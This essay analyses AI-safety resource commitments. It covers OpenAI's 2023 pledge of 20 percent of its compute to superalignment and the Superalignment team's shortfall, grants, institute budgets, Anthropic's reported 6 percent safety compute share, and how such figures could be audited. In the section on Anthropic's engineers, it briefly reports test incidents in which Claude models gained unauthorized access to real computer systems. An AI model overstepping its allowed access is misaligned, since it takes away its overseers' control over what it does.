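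Shorter versions of the pledge soon left out some of its limits. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post referred to the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Without "to date", a reader could easily think the 20 percent was a share of all the compute OpenAI would have acquired by 2027. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

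### Capacity or a fixed quantity

Even the pledge's exact wording could mean very different amounts, because "compute" can refer to capacity, such as a number of chips, or to the work those chips do over some period.

A company can dedicate 20 percent of its compute over four years in two ways, one of which gives researchers four times as much as the other. Suppose it has 1,000 chips. If it sets aside 200 of them for four years, the researchers get 800 chip-years. If it instead defines its compute as what the 1,000 chips do in one year, which is 1,000 chip-years, and hands over a fifth of that over four years, the researchers get 200 chip-years, the equivalent of 50 chips running the whole time.

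The team apparently never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20 percent. A source quoted in Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), said there were no clear metrics for doing so. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the yearly figures had to add up to 20, the last version would leave 14 to 17 percent for the final year.

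A back-loaded schedule is the hardest to check, because for three years a company following it looks the same as one that has abandoned the pledge. It is also risky for the research, because the team would have to keep its people through three years with little to work with and would get most of its compute just before the deadline for solving the problem.

### A fifth of the 2023 stock in later years

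OpenAI didn't say in 2023 how much compute it had, but figures its chief financial officer published in January 2026 make a rough calculation possible. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures measure electrical power, a reasonable stand-in for the number of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats OpenAI's capacity figures as year-end values, so OpenAI probably had less than 0.2 gigawatts when it made the pledge in July 2023. If its capacity tripled during 2023, as it did in each of the next two years, it had about 0.115 gigawatts then, and a fifth of that is 0.023 gigawatts.

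The table shows what different versions of the promise would come to as a percentage of OpenAI's capacity at the end of each year.

| Version of the promise | Gigawatts | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the estimated July 2023 capacity | 0.006 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 percent of the estimated July 2023 capacity | 0.023 | 12 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 percent of 0.2 gigawatts | 0.04 | 20 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
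| 20 percent of 0.6 gigawatts, if contracts in July 2023 already covered that much | 0.12 | 60 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 0.04 to 0.38 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the pledge covered only capacity that was already running, OpenAI could have met its literal terms while using just 1 or 2 percent of its capacity for superintelligence alignment by the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year until July 2027, using a fifth of the July 2023 stock throughout the four years would take about 1 percent of all the compute OpenAI used in that period. Spreading that fifth over the four years, at 5 percent of the stock a year, would take about 0.3 percent.

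Measuring in gigawatts also understates the decline, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If it grew at the same rate in 2023, and the researchers kept the chips they started with, their share would have fallen to about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025.

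The pledge could be much larger if it included contracts for future capacity. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, and that it relied on a single provider three years earlier. By July 2023, it may well have had agreements for data centers that weren't yet running, and "secured" would naturally describe them. OpenAI has since used the word that way. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), this meant it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts. A fifth of that is 2 gigawatts, slightly more than all the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

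The 0.6 gigawatts in the table is only an example, since the size of OpenAI's contracts in July 2023 isn't public. If that figure is right, a fifth of the secured compute would have equaled 60 percent of everything OpenAI was running at the end of 2023. The company could not realistically have provided that much at once and would have had to phase it in as new data centers opened. Counting contracts therefore makes the total pledge larger, but it also makes a slow start easier to excuse.

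### One team or many

Leike and Sutskever called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" on the problem, but they also expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to using them in finished products. They pledged the 20 percent to work on the problem, and did not say in the text that all of it would go to the Superalignment team.

OpenAI didn't promise the compute to safety in general either. If a product team helped test a method for supervising superhuman systems, OpenAI could fairly count the compute used toward the pledge. Filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT is harder to include, because it was part of the existing work that OpenAI distinguished from the new team's work in the announcement.

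A year later, in July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety", what steps it was taking to do so and, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating instead (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators' wording was broader than the original pledge because it left out "secured to date" and "superintelligence".

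In its reply, OpenAI restored the first of these limits but not the second. It described a commitment to devote at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety efforts over a "multi-year period". It wrote that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, and that it was still upholding it. On August 1, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety across the entire company, NDTV reported. He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but he didn't specify the date as of which the resources would be counted or mention superintelligence.

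Dropping the date makes the pledge much larger, because a fifth of OpenAI's capacity was 0.38 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 0.04 or less in July 2023. Widening the purpose to all safety work also makes the pledge much easier to keep, since OpenAI can count work it would have done anyway. The 2026 monitoring that Constantin reported on would probably use more compute than a fifth of the July 2023 stock, even if it covered only a tenth of OpenAI's total. OpenAI could then meet its later version of the pledge without doing any research on superintelligence.

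### What the team received

Kahn gives the most detailed account. He spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, and all of them said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Because they were measuring against that fixed amount, the popular misreading of the pledge doesn't explain the shortfall.

OpenAI did not set the promised compute aside. According to these sources, the team got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers can ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute, for new projects, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.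 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The sources disagreed about when the problems started. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning, in which case the fight over Altman can't fully explain them.

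Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, since people who left the company had to sign agreements not to criticize it. Some may also have had a grievance, and none gave Kahn an exact percentage. But they agreed on the main point, and one of the team's two leaders said something similar under his own name.

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and was sometimes "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). In the passages the press quoted, he gave no figures and did not mention the 20 percent pledge.

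Leike's other remarks are weak evidence that the missing compute hadn't gone to different safety teams. In a longer extract from the thread, reproduced in a forum post titled *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, alignment and several related topics. He probably wouldn't have written this if he thought the other safety teams were well supplied, but "bandwidth" can mean people and attention as well as chips.

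OpenAI then closed the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the team into its wider research. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. The team had published some work, including experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

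In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware.

Tech Brew doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. If it is OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2023, the team had 2 to 4 megawatts, or about 2 to 3.5 percent of the estimated July 2023 stock. That is at most about a sixth of a full 20 percent, and less than the 5 percent a year in the smaller version of the promise. It fits a schedule of 1 or 2 percent for three years, with most of the compute coming in the fourth. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, so if it intended such a schedule, the remaining compute would have had to go to somebody else.

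If the New Yorker's figure counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller, because the hardware was old. A team with 2 percent of the chips has only 1 percent of the computing power if its chips are half as fast as the average. The newest models, which an alignment team would most like to study, may also run inefficiently on old chips.

### What the compute was worth to OpenAI

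Friar's figures suggest why managers were reluctant to give up the chips. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute in all three years. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and says more of it would have brought in customers faster.

At $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, a fifth of the July 2023 stock corresponds to about $230 million a year, or a little over $900 million over four years. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 corresponds to nearly $4 billion a year. These are crude averages, because OpenAI also uses much of its compute for research, and giving up a few chips wouldn't necessarily have lost it a proportional share of customers. But in late 2023, when the company's revenue was about $2 billion a year, even $230 million a year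 was a serious amount to give up for research without an immediate product.

The alignment team also had to compete for chips every quarter. Managers could refuse each request for a reason that seemed good at the time, such as a product launch or a training run, without anyone deciding to break the promise. It is uncertain whether this is what happened, since McGrew and Murati haven't given their side.

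### OpenAI's side and the 2026 trial

OpenAI's defense is partly right. The announcement anticipated contributions from many teams, so one team's small budget doesn't prove that the company broke its pledge. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still supply the missing compute. A fifth of the compute it had in 2023 is now a small part of its capacity.

The company had also changed its view of which research was most useful. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their approach as focusing much more on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. OpenAI could reasonably come to this view, but announcing that the plan for the 20 percent had changed would have been more honest than saying the pledge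 had always covered safety across the company.

The defense is weakest on the refusals. If OpenAI was giving the promised compute to other teams working on superintelligence alignment, it could have told the senators how much when they asked, but its statement about the pledge contained no such figure. Tech Brew also reports that when the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have been confused, so the reply doesn't establish that the company had no such research, but it hardly suggests a large program.

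A court case in spring 2026 might have produced better evidence, because several former OpenAI leaders testified under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued the company for allegedly violating its charitable mission. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). His statement shows that he valued the team highly, but it doesn't establish how many chips the team had.

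The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict is not a finding that OpenAI kept the compute pledge. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had warned the lawyers early on that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

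The evidence is good enough to conclude that the Superalignment team got far less than a fifth of the 2023 compute, and that OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it. It doesn't establish how much compute OpenAI has given to superintelligence alignment as a whole since July 2023, because nobody outside the company seems to know what it counted as secured, which projects it counts toward the pledge, or how much compute it has given to this work since it closed the team.

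### What a checkable pledge would need

OpenAI could have made the same promise in a form outsiders could check. For example, it might have promised the Superalignment team 0.02 gigawatts of its newest chips from January 2024 until July 2027, and hired an auditor to publish the amount every six months. By the summer of 2024, the public would have known whether the team had the chips. Managers who turned down the team's requests would also have known that they were breaking a public commitment.

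A pledge of a fixed number of gigawatts becomes trivial as the company grows, while a pledge of a percentage of current compute would require the company to disclose its total, at least to the auditor, and to give up more chips each year. OpenAI's wording combined the weaknesses of both. It sounded like a share that would grow with the company, but the base was a fixed amount that outsiders couldn't see, and OpenAI could deliver the compute at almost any time before July 2027.

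An auditor would also have needed a way to distinguish work on superintelligence alignment from work on the next model. OpenAI could have avoided much of this difficulty by promising the compute to a named team, but it could still have changed what the team worked on. OpenAI would also have needed a rule for what would happen to the compute if the team closed.

None of this shows that 20 percent was too much. The managers who refused the team's requests were deciding how much compute OpenAI could spare, not how much the problem requires. The team's size is a better reason to think it might have been too much. A fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute would have given 25 people nearly a megawatt each, enough for several hundred of the best chips of the time, and they might not have had enough good experiments to use them all. But they were asking for more compute, so they could evidently have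 used more than 1 or 2 percent.

The pledge left almost no evidence about how much compute alignment needs, so it doesn't show that 20 percent was too little. OpenAI never published a calculation of what aligning superintelligence would take, and the team never received the full amount. If the team had received all of it and still failed by 2027, people would be arguing about whether it had needed more compute, better ideas or more time.

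## Other pledges by companies, foundations and governments

Apart from OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge, most pledges on AI safety are in money or staff. The largest are worth billions of dollars and reserve no set amount for alignment. The few that are entirely for alignment come to tens of millions.

### Anthropic's engineers

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it also announced that it would move more than 100 engineers to safety. Deutscher reports that they would add to the existing safety staff, but doesn't say how many would work on alignment or how long they would stay. Amodei calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral and hopes to formalize them over time, so for now Anthropic could probably reverse them without breaking any agreement.

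The effect also depends on which work the engineers leave. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post took the essay to mean that researchers were moving out of capabilities work, and counted this among Anthropic's costly actions. Suppose a company has 1,000 people on capabilities and 200 on safety, a safety overhead of 20 percent. If it hires 100 more safety staff, the overhead rises to 30 percent. If it moves 100 people from capabilities to safety instead, the overhead rises to 33 percent and capabilities research slows down. Moving engineers from product teams has the same effect on the overhead as hiring new ones.

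What share of Anthropic's technical staff this would be is unclear. A hundred engineers are 5 percent of 2,000 people but only 2 percent of 5,000. Compared with the number of people in the field, though, the plan is large. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A big airliner seats 300 to 400, so another hundred would be an increase of a quarter to a third. (Olson's estimate is rough, and companies have probably hired since March.)

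Anthropic has previously reassigned a larger group of staff, though not to alignment. About 150 product engineers temporarily switched to security, reliability and privacy work during an earlier push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

The new group may also do both security work and alignment research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Fixing such an environment is security work and studying why the models used the access is alignment research, but Anthropic could fairly count engineers doing either as safety staff.

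### Grants from companies

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, provided some of the money. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. Several researchers have since acknowledged the grants in their papers, so at least part of the money was paid out. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a full account of the grants.

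The whole grant program was a much cheaper pledge than the compute, costing about 4 percent of the yearly revenue that corresponded to the pledged chips. A company also can't withhold a grant it has awarded without the recipient noticing.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have pledged any specific amount of their own to alignment. But Google joined a collective pledge in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced a safety research fund of more than $10 million, with part of the money coming from philanthropists. The fund was mainly for developing better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, so alignment was at most a small part of it.

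Anthropic has made larger donations for other causes. 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic* reports $150 million for a program that places 1,000 trained fellows in nonprofits for a year to help them use AI, or $150,000 per fellow, and $200 million to support displaced workers. Anthropic describes the $200 million as money for studying and addressing AI's effects on the labor market. The two donations total $350 million, which is 35 times OpenAI's alignment grants.

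### Foundations and shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It did not set a deadline or say how it would divide the money between the two. In March 2026, it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on a longer list of areas that included jobs and community programs.

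AI resilience means preparing society for the risks of AI. The foundation said this included AI's effects on children, defenses against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Alignment research fits only under model safety, and the foundation named no amount for it.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Five percent is about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation that 2 News cites. Anthropic went public in November, and its first closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. At that valuation, 5 percent is nearly $88 billion.

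The board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline, but it can also decide to add none. The wording doesn't make clear whether each 50 percent step is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If it is measured from the baseline, a company that doubles in value has passed two steps, and the fund's stake could reach 9 percent, worth 3.6 times what it was at the start. If it is measured from the previous step, the second step comes only at 2.25 times the baseline, and the stake at double the value could reach only 7 percent, worth 2.8 times what it was at the start.

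None of the stake is earmarked for alignment, though the rules would allow a donation to an alignment nonprofit. Anthropic says it keeps safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for spending that doesn't fit inside the company, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. The main example given is AI's effect on jobs.

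ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the "public good". This includes a program in which the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate, and about half of them take part. The founders have separately pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Some of these donors may well support alignment research, but they have made no joint commitment to do so.

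### Government institutes

The British government started what is now the UK AI Security Institute with £100 million. The institute has since reported funding of £66 million a year. Much of its work is testing models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, so only part of the budget goes to alignment.

Its Alignment Project, by contrast, is entirely for alignment. The institute launched this grant program in July 2025 with £15 million from itself and several partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, the total had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI had promised £5.6 million, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects for the first round. If those projects use the whole sum, they will receive an average of about £450,000 each. Companies pay for part of the program, so adding its total to their own pledges would count some of the money twice.

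The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put its mid-2025 funding at $10 million a year, or roughly a tenth of the British institute's budget. The ratio is closer to an eighth using the £66 million a year figure. The memo credits CAISI with rigorous model evaluations despite its small budget.

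The memo proposes an expanded center that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Over the five years for which the memo recommends that Congress authorize the center, the total would be $490 million to $1.05 billion. The high end is about a tenth of the cost of the $10 billion national program that RAND analyzed.

Between 40 and 60 percent of the center's staff would do technical research. If funding were divided in proportion to staff, technical research would get $27 million to $93 million a year, but that would cover evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as well as alignment. Most of the set-up money would presumably go to a computing facility secure enough to protect models from foreign governments.

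In 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, asked Congress for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is 8.4 times its 2025 budget and almost exactly what the British institute gets. The request suggests that Congress had not yet provided anything close to the amount proposed in the earlier memo. Under the plan, CAISI would advise senior officials, write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and work with industry on technology for verifying what AI developers do. Little of this is alignment research. The think tank also wants talent and compute shifted towards making models safer if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, but those resources would come from companies, not from CAISI's $84 million.

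### Money, staff and compute on one scale

The table converts the pledges to dollars, using an assumed cost of $1 million a year per engineer, including shares, and the Federation of American Scientists' exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound.

| Pledge or budget | Dollars | Period | Part for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 100 engineers | 100 million | One year | Not specified |
| OpenAI's 2023 grants | 10 million | Once | All, broadly defined |
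| Alignment Project | 34 million | Total by February 2026 | All |
| UK AI Security Institute | 83 million | One year | Not specified |
| CAISI in mid-2025 | 10 million | One year | Not specified |
| CAISI, Institute for Progress proposal | At least 84 million | One year | Not specified |
| CAISI, Federation of American Scientists proposal | 67 to 155 million, plus set-up | One year | Some of the 40 to 60 percent for technical research |
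| OpenAI Foundation | At least 1 billion | One year from March 2026 | Not specified |
| Anthropic's fund | 48 to 88 billion in shares | No period | No set share |

The two programs devoted entirely to alignment total $44 million. If Anthropic's fund gave alignment researchers just 0.1 percent of its stake, they would receive $48 million at the lower valuation. How a small share of the largest pledges is spent could therefore matter more for alignment than all the earmarked grants.

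The $100 million for Anthropic's engineers covers only their pay. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $22 billion a year, so 1 percent of it would pay for more than 200 engineers. What the engineers can do depends largely on how many chips they get. Giving 100 engineers as much compute per person as OpenAI's pledge implied for the Superalignment team would take about 0.1 gigawatts. At OpenAI's average revenue per gigawatt, that corresponds to about $1 billion a year, ten times the engineers' pay. A pledge of staff without compute could leave them short of it, as Jan Leike's team was.

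Having the money also doesn't guarantee hiring the researchers. A government institute may have the budget for 100 experienced alignment researchers and still fail to hire them, because AI companies pay more. The Federation of American Scientists wants special hiring rules and higher pay for this reason. A university can pay more people with the same grant, since graduate students earn less, but the students may have no access to the most capable models.

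The memo cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating the most capable models would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But some tests require access to a copy of the model's weights. However many chips the center had, it would need a very secure facility to hold those weights without an unacceptable risk of theft.

Pledges of shares are the hardest to convert into annual spending. The shares' value can change by billions of dollars in a week, and selling a large stake quickly would lower the price. A fund could also hold its shares for decades. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, or $2.4 billion on $48 billion. Anthropic's fund has no such requirement because it is a limited liability company. Anthropic wholly owns the company and chose this structure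 so that it can switch between different forms of giving.

### What an outsider could check

Government budgets are the easiest pledges to check, because legislatures publish what they approve. CAISI is part of a larger agency, so its funding is clearest when Congress gives it a separate budget line, as a Federation of American Scientists memo recommends. That line would not show how much of the money went to alignment. The Federation also recommends annual reports to Congress and an independent review after three years.

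Grant programs are nearly as easy to check if the funder lists the recipients and amounts. Anyone can then ask the researchers whether the money arrived and read what they published. As a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation has to file public returns that list its larger grants. The returns appear long after the money is paid, and readers have to decide which grants were for alignment.

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's stockholders approve the transfer to its fund, and the company's filings will probably show how many shares the fund holds. They can't easily check how the fund uses those shares unless Anthropic volunteers the information, because a limited liability company doesn't have to publish its donations.

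The promise to move engineers to alignment work is the hardest to verify from outside. A company can change someone's job title in a day and change it back a few months later, and outside reviewers have found companies retreating from earlier safety pledges. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. To make the promise checkable, they could count the people working on alignment before and after the move and publish both numbers.

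## What companies report spending on safety

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute for safety research in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. The company published this figure in September. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the figure has a clear base and period and describes compute that researchers had already used.

The figure is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's AI R&D Claude carries out and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), argues for tracking compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and a future agreement to slow AI development could therefore depend on it.

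### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic counts work as safety research only if it doesn't also make models more capable, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The calculation also leaves out separate compute for safety classifiers, the programs that check for dangerous requests. For both reasons, Anthropic calls the 6 percent figure conservative. The share for alignment alone may still be lower. For example, if a third of the safety work was about misuse, alignment's share was at most 4 percent.

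Anthropic also said that safety research took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, IT之家 reports. This implies that the AI-driven part used no more than about half of all R&D compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed safety's 6 percent share of the total. If the AI-driven part used a quarter, safety research got 4 percent of the compute used for everything else. One plausible reason for such a gap is that the largest training runs, which count as capabilities work, fall mostly outside the AI-driven part.

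EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12 percent as the share of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work of any kind. IT之家's version seems more likely. It reports that Anthropic called both percentages conservative because they exclude work that also improves capabilities, a reason that would make little sense if the 12 percent measured automation.

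The company's automation index counts tasks, though it is easy to confuse with these shares. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much of each task AI performs, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index can't be converted into a share of compute, because one training run can use more compute than thousands of small tasks.

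### What the base leaves out

R&D compute excludes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers. The accounts Gan cites are consistent with R&D taking 73 percent of all compute. In that case, safety research got about 4.4 percent of the total, slightly less than the 5 percent minimum the AI Futures Project would start with. Compute and infrastructure cost about $22 billion a year, so safety research's share would be roughly $1 billion.

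Including misuse classifiers would double Anthropic's figure for safety if its compute were divided as in Larsen and Dean's sample breakdown, which uses invented numbers. In that breakdown, the classifiers use 4 percent of all compute, the same as non-capabilities R&D.

Anthropic also warns that the share of compute doesn't represent its overall effort on safety, since safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a cheap project from April 2026, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of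 combined work and roughly $18,000 of compute.

The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the project shows how little compute some safety research needs. At $1 billion a year, Anthropic's safety compute budget would cover more than 50,000 such projects at $18,000 each, so most of the 6 percent probably goes to much larger experiments.

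Safety's share of an R&D budget, measured in money, would include salaries as well as compute. Suppose a company spends $16 billion a year on R&D compute and $4 billion on R&D staff, and safety gets 6 percent of the compute and 15 percent of the staff. Safety then gets 7.8 percent of the budget. Because compute costs four times as much as staff in this example, even a fairly large safety team doesn't raise the share much.

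### One week in July

A week is about 2 percent of a year, and a laboratory's mix of work can change quickly. Suppose a big training run uses 40 of a company's 100 units of R&D compute, other capabilities work uses 54 and safety research uses 6. When the run ends, the safety team takes 10 of the free units to test the new model, and capabilities researchers take the other 30. Safety's share rises from 6 to 16 percent, then falls back after the tests, even though the company's priorities haven't changed.

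An outsider would have to know which runs were under way to judge whether the July week was typical. A company that publishes a figure for a single week, two months later, could also choose a flattering week. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and 6 percent does not seem especially flattering.

The figure is probably out of date because of the pre-training delay and staff transfers that Anthropic announced in November. If the delayed run would have used 20 percent of R&D compute, and all of that went to safety research instead, safety's share of R&D compute would rise from 6 to 26 percent during the delay. The share would stay at 6 percent if the compute went to other capabilities experiments.

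Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing development. Presumably it means safety would get more. The 6 percent is therefore what a company spends while racing others, not Anthropic's view of how much safety requires.

### Work that improves both safety and capabilities

Anthropic's rule for work with both effects may matter more than any of these exclusions. In a hypothetical interpretability project, a team builds a tool that shows which signals inside a model lead it to report that a task is finished when it isn't. Safety researchers use the tool to catch dishonest reports. Product engineers use it to fix coding agents that stop too early, and customers will gladly pay for the improvement.

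Suppose the project uses 10 percent of the laboratory's R&D compute, and another 6 percent goes to research that helps only safety. Under Anthropic's rule, none of the project counts as safety, so the safety share is 6 percent. The share is 16 percent if the whole project counts, and 11 percent if half of it does. The table shows how the gap between these figures widens when more of the work has both effects and the 6 percent stays the same.

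| Work with both effects (percent of R&D compute) | Safety share if it counts as capabilities | If half counts as each | If it counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | 26 | 46 |

If a company with Anthropic's 6 percent also used a little over 27 percent of its R&D compute for work with both effects, it could therefore meet the one-third call, at least in compute, by counting all of that work as safety.

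Splitting the project in half is simple but arbitrary. A better method would be to estimate what the company would have spent without any concern for safety. If the product engineers would have paid for 7 of the 10 points anyway, safety added 3, and its share is 9 percent. This method comes closest to measuring the alignment tax, but an auditor can't check the result against a log because it depends on what managers would have done otherwise.

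The strict rule also has a drawback as a target. A company could raise its reported number by avoiding safety research with commercial uses, even though developers are more likely to adopt methods that also improve their products. The advantage of using the rule to describe what happened in July is that the resulting number is hard to inflate.

Larsen and Dean use nearly the same definition, but the exact boundary matters less for their purpose. They want to slow AI development, so their definition works as long as a company can't use compute labeled as non-capabilities to make large gains in capabilities. For the same reason, Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. A project that uses 1 percent of R&D compute hardly affects a capabilities total of 94 percent, but it makes up a sixth of a safety share of 6 percent.

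Westover and Sheffield also suggest counting narrow safety work in the capabilities total if their definition proves too hard to apply. A company's safety share could then drop from 6 percent to zero even if its researchers kept doing the same work.

### Logging, classification and audit

Larsen and Dean's proposal is the most detailed account of how a company could produce a number like Anthropic's and let others check it. The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the GPU-hours, the type of chip and when the job ran. For R&D jobs, the log would also include the owner, the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. Without a record of which jobs and agents started which, an agent working on a safety project could launch capabilities experiments that nobody would trace back to the project.

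The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Some customer traffic would count as capabilities work, because a company can train new models on the conversations.

Idle chips have their own category, which includes spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. In the sample breakdown, 7 percent of compute is idle, and non-capabilities work gets 5.9 percent of R&D compute. That share is about the same as Anthropic's figure, but the breakdown is invented, so the similarity doesn't confirm anything. If the company counted its idle chips as part of R&D, the share would fall to 5.3 percent. Leaving new chips switched off could therefore make the share look higher or lower, depending on whether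 idle chips count as R&D.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. Regular reports would largely solve the problem of relying on a single week.

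Larsen and Dean want the reports to go through a channel with penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. Anthropic registered its shares with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), so it will have regular financial filings to use. Larsen and Dean expect executives to check the numbers more carefully if they face real liability, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying.

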